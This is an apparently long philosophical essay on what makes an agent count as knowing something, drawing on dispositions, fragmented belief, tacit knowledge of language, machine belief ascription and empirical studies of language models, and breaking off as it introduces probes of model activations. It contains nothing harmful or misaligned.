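Different people answered the two questions, so the survey doesn't show that anyone would say both that Kate knew and that she didn't believe. In *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, Rose and Schaffer (2012) therefore asked the same 35 people both questions. Eighteen said that she knew but didn't believe, and ten said that she did both. About half still said that she knew but didn't believe when the questions asked what Kate "actually" knew and believed, so participants weren't just describing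 how things seemed to Kate.

### A fragile glass packed in foam

Rose and Schaffer nevertheless think Kate believes that Elizabeth died in 1603. They distinguish a thought that someone consciously endorses from information that is available to her mind. In the second sense, you believe that seven plus five is twelve even while you are asleep. They argue that Kate has lost only the conscious thought, and that her panic keeps the belief from showing, just as packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking.

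Fragility is a disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that philosophers usually describe a disposition by a stimulus and a characteristic response, which for fragility are being struck and breaking. The simplest definition is that a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. But a glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though it doesn't break when someone drops it. The foam "masks" its fragility. *On Dispositional Masks* points out that the foam masks the fragility even if nobody ever drops the glass, so we can't always tell from what actually happens whether something is masking a disposition. According to *Lewis’ conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, most philosophers now reject the simple definition, largely because of such examples.

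Defining knowledge simply as what someone would say if asked fails in the same way. Kate can't recall the date when she reaches the exam question about it, but it is still in her memory, apparently influences what she writes, and will probably come back to her later that day. The definition can also count too much as knowledge. A courier who has heard nothing about the bridge but has a phone would correctly say that it was closed if we asked her and gave her a minute, but she would only find this out because we asked.

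To find out whether panic is masking Kate's knowledge, we could give her ten quiet minutes. But an observer needs some reason to call an obstacle a mask. Otherwise he could say that a student who never opened the textbook also knows the date, and that not having read it masks her knowledge. Rose and Schaffer treat the students differently because Kate already has the information in memory and only her recall is blocked. This seems right, but it depends on her history and on what is in her head, so an observer can't apply it from her answer alone.

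The distinction between kinds of belief may also explain the survey. If half the participants took "believes" to mean conscious belief, and everyone who thought that Kate knew also thought that she believed in the other sense, then about 43% should have said that she believed, and 37% did. When Rose and Schaffer (2013) worded the question to bring out the available-information sense, people's answers fitted the view that knowledge requires belief. *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)* (2013) reports four further studies and argues that philosophers shouldn't take that view for granted. This disagreement matters less to an observer than it seems to, because Rose and Schaffer agree with their opponents that Kate knows the date.

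Ambardekar tries to construct a case of knowledge without belief in which nothing is masked. Saraswati has read that Queen Elizabeth died in the year that the "Father of New France" sailed to Canada and, in another book, that Samuel de Champlain sailed there in 1603. She remembers the word "Père" on a statue of Champlain and works out that he is probably the "Father of New France". She isn't sure enough to accept the conclusion, but she has a minute left, so she writes "1603". Her conscious reasoning explains the answer without any hidden belief. However, it can be disputed whether she knows the date when she writes it. Ambardekar describes her evidence as only barely sufficient, and someone who doubts that a word on a statue is enough can say that she learned the date later, when she checked it in the library.

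### An ability that nobody calls on

If Ben can know about the bridge without using the information, perhaps knowing is just being able to use it. Hetherington argues in *Knowledge as Potential for Action* that knowing a truth consists of a bundle of abilities. To know that 58 + 68 = 126 is to be able to work it out, accept it, say it when someone asks, and so on. People keep abilities they aren't using, so someone who knows the sum still knows it while asleep. In another of Hetherington's examples, someone looks at a barn without consciously noticing that its roof is red. She knows the colour if she could picture or describe it when asked, even if nobody ever asks.

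The captain of the doomed ship clearly counts as knowing where the nearest bay is, since he can point to it whether or not he ever sails there. On Hetherington's view, Kate also counts as knowing the date. Without belief she has fewer of the relevant abilities, because she would hedge her answer, or give none if the exam didn't force her to, but she still has enough of them. Belief would strengthen her knowledge, but it isn't a necessary part of it.

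Critics may object that this gets the explanation backwards. We would normally say that someone can answer "126" because she knows the sum. If her knowledge is nothing more than her ability to give such answers, it doesn't seem to explain why she has the ability. Hetherington replies with an argument of Ryle's:

1. Suppose that every skilful action requires the agent to apply some separate knowledge of a truth.
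2. Applying that knowledge is itself a skilful action.
3. So it requires the agent to apply some further knowledge, and so on without end.

Nobody can apply infinitely many pieces of knowledge to ride a bicycle, so there must be some skilful actions that don't require applying any. A critic can dispute step 2, since people often seem to apply what they know automatically. Even if the argument works, it shows only that some skills don't depend on separate knowledge, and the ability to answer an exam question may still depend on it.

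Hetherington quotes with approval the philosopher C. I. Lewis's remark that "only an active being could have knowledge". Hetherington's theory can still allow that a weather watcher knows it will rain, but only because it counts inner actions, which no observer can see. His example is picturing a roof, and a weather watcher can similarly picture tomorrow's clouds.

It is also unclear how easy the action has to be. Most people can work out 58 + 68 in a few seconds. With a pencil and patience, they can also work out that 384,384 × 20,201 = 7,764,941,184, but few would say they knew this before they started. Whether someone knows an answer seems to depend on how long they take to produce it and whether they need outside help. If outside help didn't matter, the courier with the phone would know whatever she could look up.

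### Seeing a slot well enough to use it

Some people with brain damage can use information in one way but not in another. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, discuss D.F., a patient whose visual agnosia left her unable to recognise or describe shapes by sight. She can't describe the angle of a slot, or turn a card to match it when asked. But when she puts the card through the slot, she turns it correctly as she reaches out. A test that asked her to match the angle would suggest that she had no information about it.

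Blindsight is a better-known example. In the 1970s Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues studied a patient, D.B., who said he saw nothing in the left half of his visual field after surgeons removed part of his visual cortex. When the researchers persuaded him to guess, he could point to lights there and tell vertical lines from horizontal ones far more often than chance would predict. Anyone has a 50% chance of guessing right once between two options, but the probability of getting at least 27 out of 30 right by luck is only about 1 in 240,000.

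Such a score is strong evidence that visual information affects the patient's choices. It is weaker evidence of knowledge, because he may be no more confident in his right answers than in his wrong ones. Some researchers also think that people with blindsight have faint conscious vision and say they see nothing because they are cautious. If so, they are more like Jean than like someone who sees nothing.

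People with amnesia can also learn things that they don't remember learning. In 1984 Peter Graf, Larry Squire and George Mandler showed such patients a list of words, and later gave them the first three letters of each word. The patients did worse than people with normal memories when asked to use the letters to recall the list, but when asked to write the first word that came to mind, they produced words from the list about as often as anyone else.

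This doesn't establish that the patients knew which words were on the list. Seeing "market" may have made that word come to mind more easily, without leaving them any information about where they had seen it. Their answers depend on the list, as the courier's turn depends on the bridge, but we can't infer from that dependence which proposition they know, if any.

### A word that ends in "mt"

People without brain damage also have information that they can't always use. Elga and Rayo ask whether any English word ends in "mt". Many people can't think of one, although they know the word "dreamt" and how to spell it. If someone told them the answer, they might think that they already knew it.

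Elga and Rayo's answer is that the information was accessible for one purpose and not for another. They call the situation in which an agent has to choose or answer an elicitation condition, and they describe the agent's mind by listing what is immediately available in each one. Before someone solves the puzzle, part of her list is:

| Elicitation condition | Information available to her |
|---|---|
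| Someone asks whether "dreamt" is an English word ending in "mt" | It is |
| Someone asks for an English word ending in "mt" | No suitable word |

When she solves it, "dreamt" becomes available in the second condition too. Others disagree, but Elga and Rayo doubt that she also gains new information. They compare the two conditions to an ordinary phone book and one that has the same entries sorted by number. Both contain the same information, but only the second lets you quickly find out who has a particular number.

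The idea developed from Stalnaker's. According to *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, he explained why people don't know everything that follows from their beliefs partly by dividing those beliefs into separate states. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, turned this into a decision theory in which an agent has a different set of credences for each condition. The theory accounts naturally for Ben. Suppose his credence that the bridge is closed is 0.99 when he plans his journey, but he acts as if it were 0.05 when he is driving with the music on. If he stands to lose the same 20 and 60 minutes as the courier, he should turn off whenever his credence is above 1/4. He therefore plans the detour and then drives straight on, although nobody has told him anything new.

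Saying that someone like this "both believes it and doesn't" leaves out too much. In another example, a witness confidently picks bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a man without a beard. A second witness does the reverse. Each witness has contradictory beliefs about the beard, but to predict what either will do, we need to know which belief they use for which task.

On Elga and Rayo's view, a person believes something if her accessible information predicts enough of what people ordinarily expect from someone who believes it. Access in a single condition isn't enough. David Lewis tentatively suggested a more generous rule for knowledge, that a person knows P if any part of her divided mind knows it. This rule gives odd results for skills. Bicycle riders typically begin a right turn by steering left, but most would say they begin by steering right. If the information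 that guides their hands is enough for knowledge, they know something they would sincerely deny.

The conditions must also be general enough to have explanatory value. "When someone asks for a word ending in 'mt'" is useful because it covers many occasions. If we needed a new condition for each day of the week and each tone of voice, we would only be listing what the person did. Elga and Rayo recommend balancing how much the list predicts against how systematic it is, but they have no formula for doing so.

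### How much may the observer change?

Elicitation conditions can supply part of the answer. The question about "dreamt" contains the word and its last two letters, so the person only has to confirm that it is a word, and someone who said yes to everything would pass. We should also ask about invented words such as "creamt" to check that she rejects them. If she gets 20 such questions right, half of them about real words, we can rule out guessing, but we still haven't tested whether she could produce any of the words herself.

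The same problem is more serious for the go-kart that records everything and steers by bumping into walls. Adding a program that turned its recordings into a map would make it drive the next lap much better. So if we allow any change to the agent, its raw recordings count as knowledge of the track. One commenter on Flint's work is willing to say that even a rock in orbit, considered in enough physical detail, has knowledge of human affairs, because light from the Earth leaves tiny traces on it.

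Another commenter tries to say when a helmsman is using the information in a map. With invented figures, suppose we start him from 100 different places and count how often he reaches a village on time:

| What he can see | Successful journeys |
|---|---|
| Neither the map nor the coast | 30 |
| The coast only | 85 |
| The map only | 90 |
| Both | 92 |

The map helps the helmsman a great deal, and once he has it, seeing the coast adds little. So the map apparently gives him the information he would otherwise have got from the coast. If the map is in a drawer ashore, we might say he could use it, because we would only have to put it on board. But a helmsman on the other side of the world isn't trying to reach the village, so we would also have to change his goals, and the commenter leaves this problem unsolved.

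Flint gets the results he wants for the captain and the kart if he allows changes to goals but not to abilities. The captain can already read his chart, and a new destination gives him a reason to. The kart can't read its disk, and the goal of a faster lap wouldn't by itself enable it to. But we may not be able to change a program's goals without also changing its abilities. Making the kart aim for a faster lap means rewriting its software, and the new software might read the disk. To count a fact as knowledge when a language model encodes it but doesn't state it, we also have to decide which changes to the model are fair.

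A weather watcher can't pass either unless we give it some way to act. We could call this change fair, because a voice would let it report what it already understands, whereas the kart's new program would have to make sense of the recordings for the first time. This is probably the best place to draw the line, but it relies on Strawson telling us that the weather watchers understand the weather. An observer who found a silent creature rooted to the ground would have to look inside it to learn whether it lacked only a voice.

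## Can behaviour fit a piece of knowledge that the agent lacks?

A weather watcher can know that rain is coming and do nothing about it. Behaviour can also fit knowledge that an agent lacks, and an observer may then wrongly credit the agent with that knowledge. Water running down a hillside moves much like a traveller who knows the way to the lowest ground and wants to reach it. But the traveller would climb a small bank to get to a deeper valley beyond it, while the water would collect behind the bank. Programs and insects are harder to judge, and some researchers have argued that we should credit them with knowledge whenever that helps us predict their behaviour.

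### Beliefs for thermostats

McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, argues that even thermostats have beliefs. He calls ascribing a mental quality to a machine legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. His thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree too cold and off when it is a degree too warm. He ascribes to it the goal that the room should be OK, and three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. He ascribes to it no beliefs about the weather, or even about whether the heat is on.

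McCarthy (1983) admits that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, but he compares leaving out the easy cases to starting the number system at two because you don't need numbers to count nothing or one thing. Talk of beliefs can also help with repairs. When it was too hot upstairs in his house, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. The real cause was a stuck valve. He would even say that a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut still knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so could help whoever has to fix it.

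Moses's definition also gave knowledge to a lamp switch, but McCarthy requires more. The beliefs we ascribe to a machine should be fairly consistent, change sensibly as it receives information, and explain its behaviour given its goals. We should also ascribe as few as possible, so a stone that never does anything gets none. But McCarthy is not a behaviourist. He accepts that a belief need not show in behaviour, since politeness may stop someone from telling you that you are thick-headed. He also thinks a behaviourist who tried to understand a computer by defining its qualities one at a time would make no progress without supposing that it has a memory and an arithmetic unit.

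*The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980) defines knowledge by its use in predicting behaviour. An engineer can describe a computer by its circuits or by its program. Newell proposed a level above both, where we describe only an agent's goals, possible actions and knowledge. Under the one law of this level, the principle of rationality, an agent selects an action if it knows that the action will achieve one of its goals. The agent's knowledge is whatever we can ascribe to it that lets us work out its behaviour from this law. For example, if a friend knows where a restaurant is and wants to meet you there, you can expect her to arrive even if you know nothing about her brain.

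Newell calls descriptions of what an agent knows and wants "radically incomplete". In a story by Frank Stockton, a princess knows which of two doors hides a tiger and which hides her rival. Her lover must open one of them, and if he finds the rival he must marry her. The princess signals to him which door to choose, but we couldn't predict her choice even if we knew everything she knows and wants. Newell also treats an agent as knowing everything that follows from its knowledge. This assumption works well for predicting that someone who knows arithmetic can add up a column of figures, but badly for predicting what they will work out from new mathematical axioms in a short time.

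The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of predicting an agent the intentional stance. Mind Hacks' *Dennett on chess and artificial intelligence* (2007) summarises his view that beliefs are theories we use to understand how a creature or computer works, not properties of it. If we can make sense of a chess computer's moves by supposing it believes that taking the queen will give it an advantage, that is a good theory. It is useful to an opponent, who can't trace the computer's calculations during a game but can expect it to take an undefended queen.

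On Newell's definition, if an agent's behaviour completely fits a piece of knowledge, the agent has that knowledge. An observer who ascribes the wrong knowledge will sooner or later make a wrong prediction, as with the water behind the bank. This standard is reasonable for someone who only wants predictions, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether two agents that behave alike know the same things.

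### A wasp and a cricket

The digger wasp *Sphex* is a famous example of an animal whose behaviour seems to show more knowledge than it has. In Dean Wooldridge's 1963 version of the story, the wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to check that all is well, and comes out to fetch it. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. On one occasion she did this forty times. At first she seemed to know why she was checking, but the repetition suggests that she was only running through a fixed sequence. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such behaviour, and Dennett used the story for thirty years.

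Keijzer's *The Sphex story* (2013) traces the experiment to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported it in 1879. Fabre also tried it on another colony of the same species, where the wasps began to drag the cricket straight in after two or three attempts. George and Elizabeth Peckham tested an American wasp on three days, and she stopped making the extra visit after four, four and seven repeats. The book from which Wooldridge apparently took the story mentions the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph, but he left it out.

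Jane Brockmann published a much more systematic test in 1985, in which she moved the prey of 31 wasps to as many as 15 different places around the burrow.

| What the wasp did | Number of wasps |
|---|---|
| Repeated the visit all 15 times | 12 |
| Dragged the prey in without a further visit | 10 |
| Gave up looking for the prey | 5 |
| Did not finish for other reasons | 4 |

So endless repetition isn't the rule, and a wasp that does repeat the visit every time doesn't necessarily lack knowledge of the burrow. It may have a good reason to go back in. In 1959 Walter Teschner pointed out that some digger wasps go inside to turn round, so that they come out head first and can seize the prey. Brockmann thought that the repetition almost certainly helps to keep prey from getting stuck in the nest.

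Other tests suggest that digger wasps know quite a lot. In one species that Keijzer discusses, a female looks after several nests at once and brings caterpillars to each over several days. Gerard Baerends and his wife replaced some nests with plaster ones so they could change the number of caterpillars inside. How much food the wasp then brought depended on what she had found at her last inspection, and the effect could last into the next day. This is better evidence about her knowledge than a wasp's behaviour when someone moves a cricket.

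### A queen that comes out early

Dennett described a case in which it is useful to ascribe a belief to an agent although nothing in the agent seems to correspond to it. In a passage quoted by Cummins (1986) in *Inexplicit Information*, a designer of chess programs complains about a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark helps an opponent, who can usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But Dennett says the program contains nothing like the sentence "I should get my queen out early".

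Cummins accepts that the remark is useful and asks what makes the program behave as it does. He considers several possibilities, including these:

- The program considers its least valuable pieces first, and moves a more valuable one only if it finds no acceptable move with the others. It rates aggressive moves highly. Few moves with the lesser pieces are aggressive early in the game, so it soon turns to the queen.
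- The program tries to control the centre with poor tactics. Good opponents exploit them, and it then has to bring out the queen to protect its knights.
- The program contains an instruction to bring out the queen if it is early in the game.

We can separate these with further tests. We could let the program play someone who never threatens its knights, or we could make it value aggressive moves less:

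| Why the queen comes out early | If nobody threatens the knights | If the program values aggression less |
|---|---|---|
| Order of pieces and a taste for aggression | Still comes out early | Comes out later |
| Poor tactics in the centre | Stays back | Still comes out early |
| An instruction | Still comes out early | Still comes out early |

In the second case, whether the queen comes out early depends as much on the opponents as on the program. Cummins compares this to directions to his house that rely on where a neighbour parks. They usually get you there, but you can't work out from the directions alone where Cummins lives, and they may take you to the wrong place when the neighbour is out.

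Cummins denies that even the third program believes it should get its queen out early, though it seems the best candidate for a believer because it contains the rule. The program represents the positions of the pieces and reasons from them, but it only carries out the instruction about the queen, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. Unlike the programmer, who believed the rule, the program can't use it as a premise or weigh it against the evidence of the games it has lost.

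Behaviour can still distinguish a believer from the program if we look beyond the program's own opening moves. A person who believed in bringing the queen out early could recommend it to a pupil, criticise a player who kept hers back, and change her mind after losing a few games, whereas the program only follows the rule in its own play. Cummins also requires the believer to represent what it believes, which seems too strict. Most people know that a bridge is heavier than a sandwich, although few have ever represented this. They can work it out at once when they need it, and then reason from it like anything else they know.

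### A machine that looks up its answers

Many programs that appear to understand a conversation fail as soon as someone varies the questions. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* explains that if you typed that your father was afraid of everybody, the program might ask what else came to mind when you thought of your father, because "father" ranked above "everybody" on its list. Presumably it would have asked the same thing if you had typed that your father was a prime number.

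Block considered the proposal that being intelligent means being able to respond sensibly to whatever anyone might type. The proposal covers what an agent would say as well as what it does say, and it allows for an intelligent machine that is unwilling to talk. Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and gives the next line. It would respond sensibly to anything, so no question could reveal that it only looks up what its makers wrote.

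The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* notes that people often describe this machine, nicknamed "Blockhead", as a knockdown objection to purely behavioural tests of mind. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the agent produces it, but he doesn't require the agent to work as we do. Two machines could both be intelligent even if one reasoned directly with English sentences and the other first translated them into an artificial language. Blockhead differs from both because it doesn't reason with its stored conversations at all.

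The machine, like a stored list of primes, can still be a good source of facts that its makers knew, such as the capital of Austria. But if someone asks whether the bridge is closed today, the machine gives the same reply either way, because nothing connects it to the bridge. It might say, "I haven't been out this morning." This sensible reply would pass Block's test, but a test of whether the machine's answers depend on whether the bridge is closed would show that it doesn't know.

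The machine is also far too big to build. If a person can choose from 10,000 remarks at each of 20 turns, the machine needs a reply for each of about 10⁸⁰ possible sequences, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block's machine still counts against the definition, but a real program that can talk sensibly about anything for an hour can't be doing it by looking up whole conversations. Lookup is a plausible alternative explanation only when the list can be short, as with the robot that stored which of two buttons to press.

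### Rules that speakers can't state

English speakers end "cats" with an *s* sound and "dogs" with a *z* sound, and most have never noticed. In 1958 Jean Berko showed young children a drawing of an invented creature called a "wug" and asked what two of them would be called. Most added a *z* sound. They couldn't have memorised the answer, because they had never heard the word.

Noam Chomsky claims that speakers know the rules of their language, including many far more complicated than this one. He had earlier preferred the term "competence", and in a passage that Newell quotes, he says this was partly to avoid having to explain what such knowledge is. Philosophers often call it tacit knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*, it differs from ordinary knowledge because people can rarely, if ever, say what they know, and it is largely inaccessible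 to consciousness.

W. V. Quine objected in 1970 that linguists were confusing behaviour that fits a rule with behaviour guided by it. Behaviour fits a rule if the rule describes it correctly, but is guided by the rule only if the agent knows the rule and can state it. A falling stone fits the law of gravity but isn't guided by it. The children's plurals fit the rule about *s* and *z*, while a foreign student who has memorised the rule from a textbook may be guided by it. Chomsky needs something in between, a rule that guides speakers who can't state it. But two different sets of rules can allow exactly the same sentences, and a speaker's behaviour then fits both equally well. Quine wanted to know what could make only one of them the set that guides her.

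Stephen Stich suggested in 1978 that such rules are not objects of belief. He called the states that carry them "subdoxastic", meaning below the level of belief. These states help to produce our beliefs, for example about whether a sentence is grammatical, but we can't become conscious of them, and they don't combine freely with our other beliefs. Suppose a linguist believes that if a certain rule is part of English, then Chomsky is mistaken. If she also believes the rule is part of English, she will probably conclude that he is. But if the rule is only at work in the part of her mind that processes language, she won't draw this conclusion, however often she uses the rule when she speaks.

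The philosopher Gareth Evans made a similar distinction with the example of a rat that avoids a food that once made it sick. In Crispin Wright's account of the example, quoted in In the Space of Reasons' *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning* (2020), a person who believes the food is poisonous may avoid it too, but she may also warn her family, or take small doses to build up resistance. Her belief can serve many different projects, whereas the rat's state only makes it avoid the food. Evans thought tacit knowledge of a language resembles the rat's state, since it shows only in speaking and understanding. The chess program that merely carries out its instruction about the queen is much like the rat.

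### One hundred sentences

Evans nevertheless thought that one set of rules could describe a speaker better than another that fits the same sentences. In 1981 he imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates. Each sentence consists of one name and one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. If "b" is the name of Harry and "F" means bald, "Fb" means that Harry is bald. Speakers could master the language in at least three ways:

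| Speaker | What she has | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | A separate rule for each sentence | 100 |
| Beth | A rule for each name and each predicate, and one for combining them | 21 |
| Cora | A rule for each name and each predicate, with the method of combining built into the predicate rules | 20 |

All three understand each of the 100 sentences in the same way, so we can't tell them apart by testing them on these sentences.

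We can distinguish Anna from Beth by teaching them a new name. Suppose we tell them that "Fk" means that Mary is bald. Once Beth works out that "k" names Mary, she can understand the nine other sentences that combine "k" with a predicate she knows. Anna has learned only one sentence and needs nine more lessons to catch up. Speakers of real languages are like Beth in this respect. If you hear that your new neighbour Priya is a dentist, you don't need a separate lesson to understand the sentence "Priya is bald".

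Anna and Beth would also lose their understanding in different ways. If an injury destroys Beth's rule for "b", she stops understanding all ten sentences about Harry and keeps the other 90. Anna can forget "Fb" and still understand both "Gb" and "Fa". She could lose exactly the ten sentences about Harry, but only by coincidence. If she lost ten sentences at random, the chance that they would all share a name or all share a predicate would be 20 divided by the number of ways to choose ten sentences from 100, or about 1 in 870 billion.

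Martin Davies (1987) turned these patterns into a requirement about causes. Roughly, a speaker tacitly knows a rule only if she has a single state that helps to cause her understanding of every sentence that depends on the rule. Beth has one state that helps to explain how she understands all ten sentences about Harry. Anna has ten separate states, so she doesn't tacitly know the rule that "b" names Harry, although everything she says about him fits it. This requirement answers Quine's question about what could favour one of two equivalent sets of rules. Wright (1986), in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project*, points out that on such a view, a satisfactory theory of meaning must be sensitive to the causal structure of states that are presumably in the speaker's nervous system.

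Davies asks in the subtitle of his paper whether a 5% difference can matter, meaning the difference between 20 rules and 21. He thought it could, because Beth and Cora would revise their rules differently. Suppose speakers start using "Fb" to mean that Harry used to be bald, and change all the other sentences in the same way. Beth only has to revise her one rule for combining names with predicates. Cora has to revise ten rules, and halfway through she might understand "Fb" in the new way and "Gb" in the old one.

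### Damage that gives the wrong answer

Davies also found a case in which the pattern of loss is misleading. Another speaker, like Anna, has 100 separate rules. Her brain stores them in a grid with a row for each name and a column for each predicate. Two kinds of nutrient keep the cells working, and we can suppose that one flows along the rows and the other down the columns. If the supply to Harry's row fails, she loses all ten sentences about Harry at once, as Beth would. But she has no rule for the name "b", and she loses the sentences together only because their rules are stored in the same row.

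A correction would reveal this. If we tell Beth that "b" is the name of Tom, or let her work it out from one sentence, she will change her understanding of all ten sentences, whereas the speaker with the grid will change only the sentence we corrected. Davies therefore preferred to look at how speakers revise their rules. *In the Space of Reasons* raises the possibility of a similar trick for revision. Perhaps some mechanism copies each correction along the row. But it would have to find the part of each cell that is about Harry and replace it with something about Tom, without disturbing the part about being bald. A speaker with such a mechanism has something that handles the name separately from the predicates, so it is no longer clear that she lacks the rule.

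These tests still use counterfactuals, but they cover what the speaker would say after a lesson, an injury or a correction, as well as what she would say now. Even the added counterfactuals aren't enough to define what she knows. Block's machine would pass the learning test, because its makers listed conversations in which someone introduces a new name and then uses it. It would fail the damage test, since we could delete one stored conversation without affecting the rest. But the speaker with the grid shows that damage can mislead us too. For Davies, what the speaker knows depends on the causes of her understanding, and the pattern of her mistakes is evidence of those causes.

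An observer can gather that evidence without examining anyone's brain. Learning is usually the easiest to test, since we can teach a speaker a new name without harming her. The observer still has to know which sentences depend on which rules, and a real language has far more than 100 sentences and far more than three plausible sets of rules.

A speaker who meets Davies's requirement may still not know the rule in any ordinary sense. Wright objected that a shared cause might show only that she responds to the form of the word "b", not that she has information about what it refers to. Alexander Miller replied that a theory that has to give the right meanings for whole sentences is a theory of meaning, whatever its separate rules state. *In the Space of Reasons* still denies that tacit knowledge is a form of knowledge, because the speaker can't give it as a reason or use its concepts. "Tacit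 information" would be a safer name for it. The children who gave "wug" the right plural had information about when to use a *z* sound and could apply it to a word they had never heard, but they couldn't have used it to correct a textbook that stated the rule wrongly.

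## Do language models know things by these tests?

The children who gave "wug" the right plural could follow a rule that they couldn't state. Language models often have the opposite problem: they can state a rule but not follow it. A language model is a program that has learned, from an enormous amount of text, to predict the next word or piece of a word. It can explain the rule about *s* and *z*, but the explanation doesn't show whether the model would follow the rule.

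Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul proposed a modest standard in "From task structures to world models" (2024). They credit language models with "instrumental knowledge", which a model gains by using next-word prediction as an instrument. They contrast it with people's "worldly" knowledge, which they connect with world models, meaning structured internal representations of how things are and how they would change. A courier with a world model of her district, for example, can work out a route she has never ridden, which she couldn't do from memorised directions alone. It is not yet known how much of a world model language models acquire as they gain instrumental knowledge.

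### Five definitions and a platypus

In 2019 Fabio Petroni and colleagues counted a model as knowing a fact if it correctly filled the blank in a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __". But a model that fills in "Berlin" may fill in "Hamburg" if someone rewords the sentence. In *Defining Knowledge* (2024), Fierro, Dhar and colleagues looked for a better standard in philosophy. They adapted five definitions of knowledge to language models and asked 105 people what they thought of the originals. About 53 called themselves philosophers and 38 computer scientists.

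| To know P is to | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Have a true belief that P | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Have a justified true belief that P | 47% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Have P in a store of known propositions | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Truly believe P out of intellectual virtue, such as aiming at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Believe P, where the belief leads to correct predictions | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

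The most popular definition overall is also one of the hardest to apply, and Fierro and colleagues say that how to test a model for intellectual virtue is an open question. They mistakenly credit justified true belief to Nozick, whose theory leaves justification out. None of the five definitions depends on what the model would have answered if P had been false, so tracking is missing from the list.

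Fierro and colleagues define a model's belief in P as high confidence in P compared with its alternatives. Their true-belief definition is much stricter than the survey's, because the model must also believe everything that follows from P and nothing that contradicts it. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on the proposition that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that mammals don't lay eggs and that platypuses do. By this definition, it doesn't know that platypuses are mammals. By the justification definition it does, because it could explain step by step why they count as mammals. It also passes the prediction test, since "mammals don't lay eggs" is nearly always right.

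I doubt the failure means much. Many people would say that mammals don't lay eggs, just as they would say that birds fly, without meaning that there are no exceptions. And nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs, so by the strict definition people wouldn't know anything either.

Asked whether language models actually know things, 54% of the philosophers surveyed said no and 11% said yes. Among the computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes, but the 34% were only about 13 people. Most of those who said no did not reject non-human knowledge in general, since only 22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists ruled it out. The answers date from 2024 and might be different for later models.

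### Working out the best choice and not making it

Suppose a gambler has won 18 of 30 plays on one slot machine and 2 of 4 on another. The first has the better record, but she has hardly tested the second. A standard rule called UCB, for "upper confidence bound", adds a bonus to each machine's average, and the bonus is larger the less often she has played that machine. In a common version, the first machine scores about 1.08 and the second about 1.83, so she should play the second again.

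*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes a test of this kind on Google's Gemma2 27B. The model had to write out the UCB rule, calculate the score of each option and then choose. Its workings were correct 89% of the time, but it didn't reliably choose the option with the highest score, and tended to pick the best of the options it had already tried.

If knowledge is an ability, as Hetherington thinks, the model knew which option had the highest score, because it could work it out and write it down. Stalnaker's account counts against this, since the model didn't act in the way that would have served its goal if that option was best. But that assumes its goal was to follow the rule. A model that has learned from human writing may have a strong habit of picking whatever has worked so far, much as Ben drove past his turning although he had read about the closed bridge. Ryle's point that applying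 a rule is a skill of its own is also relevant, because the model may have learned to calculate scores without learning to use them.

The models in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) were asked questions whose outcomes they could not predict, and could either commit to an answer or decline. As the researchers added fabricated evidence, the rate at which the models committed changed by 48 percentage points, but their stated probabilities moved only about 3 points further from 50%. In 89% of the cases where a model committed to an answer, it also reported having almost no predictive edge.

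A small change in credence can produce a large change in behaviour if most credences lie just below the point at which acting becomes worthwhile. Suppose a model commits whenever its credence in an answer is above 53%. Raising its credence from 51% to 54% on every question would then change every decision. But 53% is a sensible threshold only if a wrong answer is about 1.13 times as bad as a right one is good, and a model that gave mistakes more weight should have declined. The evidence may instead have changed the model's goal rather than its beliefs. The model may take a long report from an authoritative panel as a request for a firm answer. An observer who sees only the commitments can't separate these explanations, for the same reason he couldn't separate Mr Smith's credence from his wants.

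The models also seem to have had information they didn't use. On one set of items, they chose correctly between acting and declining 67.9% of the time. An observer using the signal that the researchers elicited from the same models would have done about 16 points better.

Stated probabilities are sometimes more closely related to choices. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compares the probabilities that models reported with their choices when the same uncertain question was framed as different decisions. Even the less capable models behaved as if they had a degree of belief that carried over from one framing to another. But they didn't act as if they were applying the rule in their instructions to the probability they reported. For example, they often needed more confidence to act when the decision was a bet. The strongest model came closest to following the instructions exactly.

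This is good support for Ramsey's approach, and for his later caution about it. One number per question helps to predict many choices, which is what he wanted from a credence, and nothing inside the model has to correspond to that number. The reluctance to bet is most naturally explained by a difference in wants, or in whatever a model has instead of wants. Because of it, we can't infer a model's credence from a choice in one framing unless we already know the threshold for that framing.

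### Moving a piece inside the model

An observer who suspects that a model has information it isn't using can look for it in the model's activations. These are long lists of numbers that the model computes from the text so far at each step and uses to compute the next word. A probe is a small, separate program trained to read a particular fact from these numbers.

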